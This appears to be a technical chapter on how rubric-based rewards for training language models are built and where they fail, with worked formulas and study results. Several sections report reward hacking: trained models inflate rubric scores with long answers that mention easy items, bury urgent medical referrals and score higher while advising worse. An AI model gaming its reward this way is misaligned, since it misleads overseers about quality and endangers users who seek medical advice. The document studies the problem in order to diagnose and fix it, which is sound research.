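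CERT/CC, a security center at the same university, has designed an alternative that avoids arithmetic. The goals of CERT/CC's *Representing Information* include qualitative inputs, qualitative outputs, and no unjustified shift to calculation in between. A table lists the combinations of categories and gives a decision for each. CERT/CC has also rebuilt version 4.0 this way, with severity ratings such as "high" and "critical" instead of numerical scores. Since the method uses no numbers, renumbering cannot change the result. Whoever fills in the table still has to decide, row by row, whether an easy attack with small effects is more urgent than a difficult one with large effects. Readers can point to a row they disagree with more easily than they can dispute a constant such as 6.42.

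## Rubric scores as training rewards

A developer can train a model on arithmetic by checking each answer against the correct one. Medical advice and essays have no single correct answer, so developers increasingly train models on them with rubrics. A rubric here is a list of criteria for responses to one prompt. A judge, usually another AI model, decides which criteria a response meets, and a formula turns those verdicts into one number. Training then makes responses with high numbers more likely. Unlike a pairwise reward model, which learns its numbers from people's choices, a rubric reward adds up separate scores, so it has to meet the conditions for adding across criteria.

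### How verdicts become a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an AI model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. Let cⱼ be 1 if a response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and let wⱼ be the criterion's weight. The reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

For each prompt, the model in training writes 16 responses. GRPO standardizes the rewards within each prompt, then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

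One of their prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending a safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the safe dose gets 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A response that recommends the safe dose but leaves out the calculation steps, the patient's data and the optional remark gets 3.6/5.3, or 0.68. Training would therefore favor the response without the safe dose.

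Yes-or-no verdicts avoid the problem of unequal steps, because a scale with two values has only one step. The formula still needs weights that correctly reflect how much each criterion matters relative to the others. It also assumes that meeting a criterion is worth the same whatever else the response contains. Dividing by the total weight is meant to make rewards comparable across prompts, but it has no effect under GRPO, which standardizes the rewards for each prompt and so cancels any constant factor they share.

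Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This removes the hand-set weights, but the judge then applies its own weights, which nobody can inspect, and training on the ratings assumes that the ten categories are equally spaced. Training on the overall rating still gave better results than training on the weighted sum. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. Importance labels seemed to matter little, since the HealthBench score was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them.

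### When medical answers score higher and get worse

HealthBench grades each answer on criteria written for that conversation, so a model trained on similar rubrics could raise its score without giving better advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests for this with two measures. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, and appropriateness is based on general criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both, while a different model supplied the rewards during training.

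The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the weighted sum for 300 steps. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell in a model twice the size, from 62.5 to 29.5. Two AI judges comparing pairs of answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of the pairs it could decide and the other in 94%. The average answer had grown from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Given only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

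The researchers' proposed explanation is that a sum rewards meeting an easy criterion as much as meeting a hard one with the same weight. They checked this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. On a reward scale with a maximum of 100, mentioning an item from the rubric without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point effect of a harmless rewording.

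They then changed one part of the training at a time. Each result below for a trained model is an average over three training runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for leaving the starting model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
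| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, the researchers' own method | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved them. The strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the model close to where it started. A penalty a quarter as strong left appropriateness at 27.9. The training data do not seem to be at fault either, since training the model to imitate good responses from the same dataset, without a reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Another company's judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the trained models nearly the same way.

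The control most relevant to measurement tripled the weight of critical criteria. If the only problem were that the score traded criteria off at the wrong rate, better weights should have helped, and these did not. But this control tested only one set of weights, and a model can still make up for missing a triple-weighted criterion by meeting four easy ones.

Grouping changes the formula more deeply. The researchers divided each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria if the response meets all of them, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a group has three criteria with a weight of 1 each, and the model meets them independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. In a sum, raising p₁ from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the expected score. In the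 group it adds

3 · p₂ · p₃,

which is 2.43 if the other two probabilities are 0.9 and only 0.12 if they are 0.2. Mentioning one easy item therefore earns almost nothing when the rest of the group is likely to fail.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric also has DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrite each group as a paragraph that ends with a sentence about what would make a response fail, such as delaying urgent care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also judged the results, but appropriateness changed by less than two points when another model did the rewriting.

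The grouping result is strong evidence that summing separate verdicts caused part of the damage, because the criteria and training method stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for requiring every criterion in a group to hold, because a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and asking for one overall rating worked just as well. The overall rating is also a less controlled comparison than grouping, since a judge rating the whole response may penalize rambling even if no criterion mentions it. None of these methods came close to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so extra material can still raise the reward, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters.

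The effect was much weaker outside medicine. On a separate test with four general criteria and 200 prompts per subject, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised it by 16.0 in writing. The judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and disagreed with each other about science. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has no firm explanation for the improvement in writing. Grouping the original science criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science criteria often require work such as deriving a threshold energy, and merely naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 trials. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others, so the results cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

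### Equal weights and unequal influence

Some judges give a continuous score for each criterion instead of a verdict. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the log probability that the judge answers "Yes" minus the log probability that it answers "No". It defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that actually meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. If a judge's gain is larger for formatting than for accuracy, formatting will therefore have more influence, even if the two have equal weights.

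Let K be the number of criteria, Δₖ the gain of criterion k, and Δ̄ the average gain. Let Yᵢₖ be 1 if response i really meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and let Sᵢ be the number of criteria it meets. Each score also contains noise εᵢₖ, the amount by which it differs from the judge's average for responses of the same kind. The difference between two responses' rewards is then exactly

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = Δ̄(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/K + (1/K) Σ (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ) + (1/K) Σ (εᵢₖ − εⱼₖ).

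The terms are a base signal, which favors the response that meets more criteria, an imbalance from the unequal gains, and the noise.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 12, 3 and 3, which average 6. Response M meets the last two criteria and response N meets only the first. Response P meets the first criterion and response Q meets none, but noise adds 4 points to Q's score on the third. The table shows M's lead over N and P's lead over Q.

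| Comparison | Base signal | Imbalance | Noise | Lead | Lead after equalizing gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M over N | 2 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 0.33 |
| P over Q | 2 | 2 | −1.33 | 2.67 | −0.11 |

M ranks below N on raw scores, although M meets more criteria. Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain corrects this by giving every criterion a gain of 1, but it also divides the noise. Q's 4 points of noise become 4/3, which is more than the 1 point P earns for meeting a criterion, so P falls behind Q.

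Fan and colleagues found both effects in real scores. The raw scores put 99.00% of pairs in the right order when the imbalance favored the better response, and 86.44% when it favored the worse one. But equalizing the gains using the true labels reduced the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order from 75.30% to 70.26%. They attribute the drop to noise in criteria with small gains, which equalizing amplified.

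Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. Fan and colleagues calculated gains separately for each group of responses. If every response in a group met a criterion, or none did, there was no gain to divide by, so they left that criterion's scores in the old units. Four points of noise on such a criterion would then outweigh three other criteria that a response really meets. The results fit this explanation. When the scores were verdicts coded 0 and 1, the old and new units were similar, and equalizing changed the result by less than a point. The experiment therefore shows that this correction failed, but not that a common unit is undesirable.

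Their own solution limits extreme scores. It finds the centers of the low and high scores in each group of responses, then replaces any score below the low center or above the high center with that center. This raised the share of perfectly ordered groups to 77.22%. But the "right order" in these tests ranks responses by the number of criteria they meet. A method can reproduce that order perfectly and still give a higher score to a long answer with a buried referral.

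The benchmark's official weights were no more reliable than equal weights. They lowered accuracy in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two, even though the test based the correct order on those same official weights. A criterion's actual influence is its weight times its gain, so a weight chosen to match the criterion's importance can still give it too much or too little influence.

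### Ranking answers and training on the score

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) seems to contradict the finding that the formula matters so much. The study kept the criteria and the judges' verdicts fixed and compared four ways of combining them, some of which weighted all the criteria together and others within a hierarchy. The better answer got the higher score in 71.3% to 73.3% of pairs, depending on the method. Qian and colleagues conclude that how developers design criteria matters more than how they add them up.

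All four methods were weighted sums, so the study did not test groups of criteria that must all be met. It also used finished answers. In ordinary answers, good qualities probably often occur together. A response that identifies an emergency, for example, is also likely to mention fluids and warning signs, so different formulas will mostly give similar results. But training changes which answers the model gives. If an answer full of easy items can get a high reward without the key decision, training will make such answers common even if they were rare at the start. This can happen quickly. In a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

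As with reward models, training uses more than the order of the rewards. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Their average is 0.47, so GRPO makes the middle response less likely. If the rewards are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the order is the same but the average is 0.63, so GRPO makes the middle response more likely. Two formulas can therefore rank every response identically and still have opposite effects on how likely a response becomes.

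Fan and colleagues tested scores both by ranking existing answers and by training on them. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, the share of groups ranked perfectly differed by less than one percentage point between raw scores and scores converted to probabilities. The model being trained scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training. After training on writing prompts with the same judge, it scored 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with limited scores. Ranking accuracy is good evidence about a formula for choosing among existing answers, but a developer who plans to train on the score also needs to examine the answers that training produces.

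### Other formulas and what they assume

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the weighted sum. Each one relies on a different property of the judge's scores.

| Formula | What the scores must record |
|---|---|
| Gate on essential criteria | A pass mark for each essential criterion, and whatever the sum of the rest requires |
| Graph of dependent criteria | The actual probability that a response meets each criterion |
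| Fused orderings | An order on each criterion, and a common unit for the numbers derived from it |
| Expected rating | Equal steps between the judge's categories |

**Gates.** Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is a weighted sum. A gate normally needs only an ordering of scores and a pass mark, but the researchers first stretch each criterion's scores to spread out the responses to a prompt. For example, if all the responses score well, but one gets 0.91 on two essential criteria and another gets 0.99 on both, stretching turns these scores into 0.5 and 1, so the first response gets a reward of zero. If every response had scored 0.91, all of them would have received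 full credit. Whether a response passes the gate therefore depends on the other responses as well as on a fixed standard. The method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks, but the two methods differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the gate's effect.

A gate can also filter training data. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) describes an AI agent whose attempt at a task scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. The attempt's weighted average of 3.8 passes an overall cutoff of 3.5, but a separate cutoff for each criterion rejects it for its reasoning. A model trained on attempts selected with separate cutoffs completed 27.8% of web tasks, compared with 24.3% when selection used only the weighted average.

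**Graphs of dependent criteria.** Some criteria matter only if a response meets others. Citing evidence, for example, deserves little credit when the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such links as a graph. If pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, its adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ · Π [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ],

where the product covers the criteria j that i depends on, and λⱼᵢ is the share of credit that remains if a response fails j. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when criterion i doesn't apply at all without j. If the judge gives 0.9 for evidence and 0.3 for accuracy, and accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40.

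This calculation treats the judge's scores as probabilities, which can't be recoded, even by changing the unit. If responses with an accuracy score of 0.3 are accurate 60% of the time, the adjusted score should be 0.61. In training with Qwen2.5-7B, the graph scored 62.9 on part of HealthBench, a plain sum scored 56.7, and a strict gate, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, scored 54.6.

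The strict gate's poor result is compatible with the benefits of grouping in the medical experiment, because a strict rule magnifies judges' mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects a criterion 10% of the time, a perfect response loses 10% of its score on average under a sum. If five criteria must all hold for a group to earn credit, the response gets no credit for that group 41% of the time. The tests also measured different things. HealthBench's ordinary score measures coverage, which rose in the medical experiment even as the advice got worse.

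**Fused orderings.** RLVR², a method that Fan and colleagues tested against their own, keeps only the order of the responses on each criterion. It converts these orders into wins, ties and losses, fits a Bradley–Terry model for each criterion and averages the resulting numbers. Any increasing recoding of a criterion's scores leaves the result unchanged, so a criterion gains no extra influence when the judge is very decisive about it. But the average still assumes that one unit of the fitted numbers means the same amount on every criterion. The method also discards useful information about the size of differences, so when two responses both clearly meet a criterion, a tiny difference in the judge's confidence can count as a win. With Mistral-7B, RLVR² ranked 65.95% of groups perfectly, compared with 75.30% for raw scores. With the stronger judge, it was about equal to raw scores on one dataset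 and slightly better on the other (38.76% against 36.99%).

**Expected ratings.** A language model that rates a response from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each number before it produces one. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, average the categories by these probabilities:

E = Σ k · p(k).

Suppose a judge is certain that one response deserves a 4, and gives another a 60% chance of deserving a 5 and a 40% chance of deserving a 2. The expected ratings are 4 and 3.8. If the top category is coded 6 instead of 5, they become 4 and 4.4, and the second response ranks higher. Although expected ratings can be fractional, they depend on the spacing of the categories just as much as averages over several raters do. The probability that a response deserves a 4 or more would depend only on the order of the categories.

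Liu and colleagues combine two judges by giving more weight to the one whose probabilities have the smaller variance, and this variance also depends on the spacing. The method alone scored 0.330 on HealthBench, slightly below the 0.338 of the better judge on its own. It scored 0.364 when the researchers also excluded from training any responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from excluding disputed cases, not from the finer scale.

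### Failures of the scale and failures of the criteria

The scale is at fault when the judge notices the difference between a good response and a bad one, but the scores don't reflect how much it matters. Unequal gains are an example, and better numbers could in principle correct them. The criteria are at fault when two responses get the same verdicts even though one is much worse. Weights, groups and gates can't separate them, because these formulas use only the verdicts. A third failure occurs when easy items make up for a missed emergency in the sum. The verdicts may be correct and the weights reasonable, but the value of meeting one criterion depends on whether another is met, and no set of fixed weights can express that.

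The medical experiment also provides evidence that the rubrics lacked necessary criteria. Adding an unnecessary, risky test to an answer did not lower the weighted sum, since no criterion forbade it. The added test lowered the reward by only 1.4 points when the same criteria were grouped, but by 5.8 under ProRubric, because ProRubric's sentences about failure add requirements that the original rubric lacked. In another trial, the researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as from grouping. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not count this criterion as part of its method because the criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. This resemblance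 calls for caution, but the result still suggests that the missing criterion and the weighted sum each caused a substantial part of the decline. An earlier study by Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the same kind of decline to rubrics that leave out important failures.

Training can also produce long answers when no scores are summed. Liu and colleagues asked their judges for one overall rating, and with one judge the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to 97%. When they trained with another judge and added a length penalty, answers stayed nearly as short as the untrained model's and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. The rubric had no criterion for brevity, and changing the scale could not have added one.

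Such gaps are probably common, because AI models write many of the rubrics. Qian and colleagues compared these rubrics with ones that experts wrote for the same prompts. Their best method found 57% of the experts' criteria according to one judge and 44% according to another. Choosing criteria by their statistical behavior does not solve this. When the researchers chose criteria only by how well they separated good responses from bad ones and how consistent their scores were, about 18% of the chosen criteria did not fit the task.

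A developer can check for these failures before training by repeating the editing test and recording the verdicts as well as the reward. The test starts by deleting the most important recommendation from a good answer. If a verdict changes but the reward barely does, the weights or the formula need checking. If no verdict changes, either the rubric has no criterion for that recommendation or the judge missed the deletion, and someone has to read the rubric and the answer to find out which.
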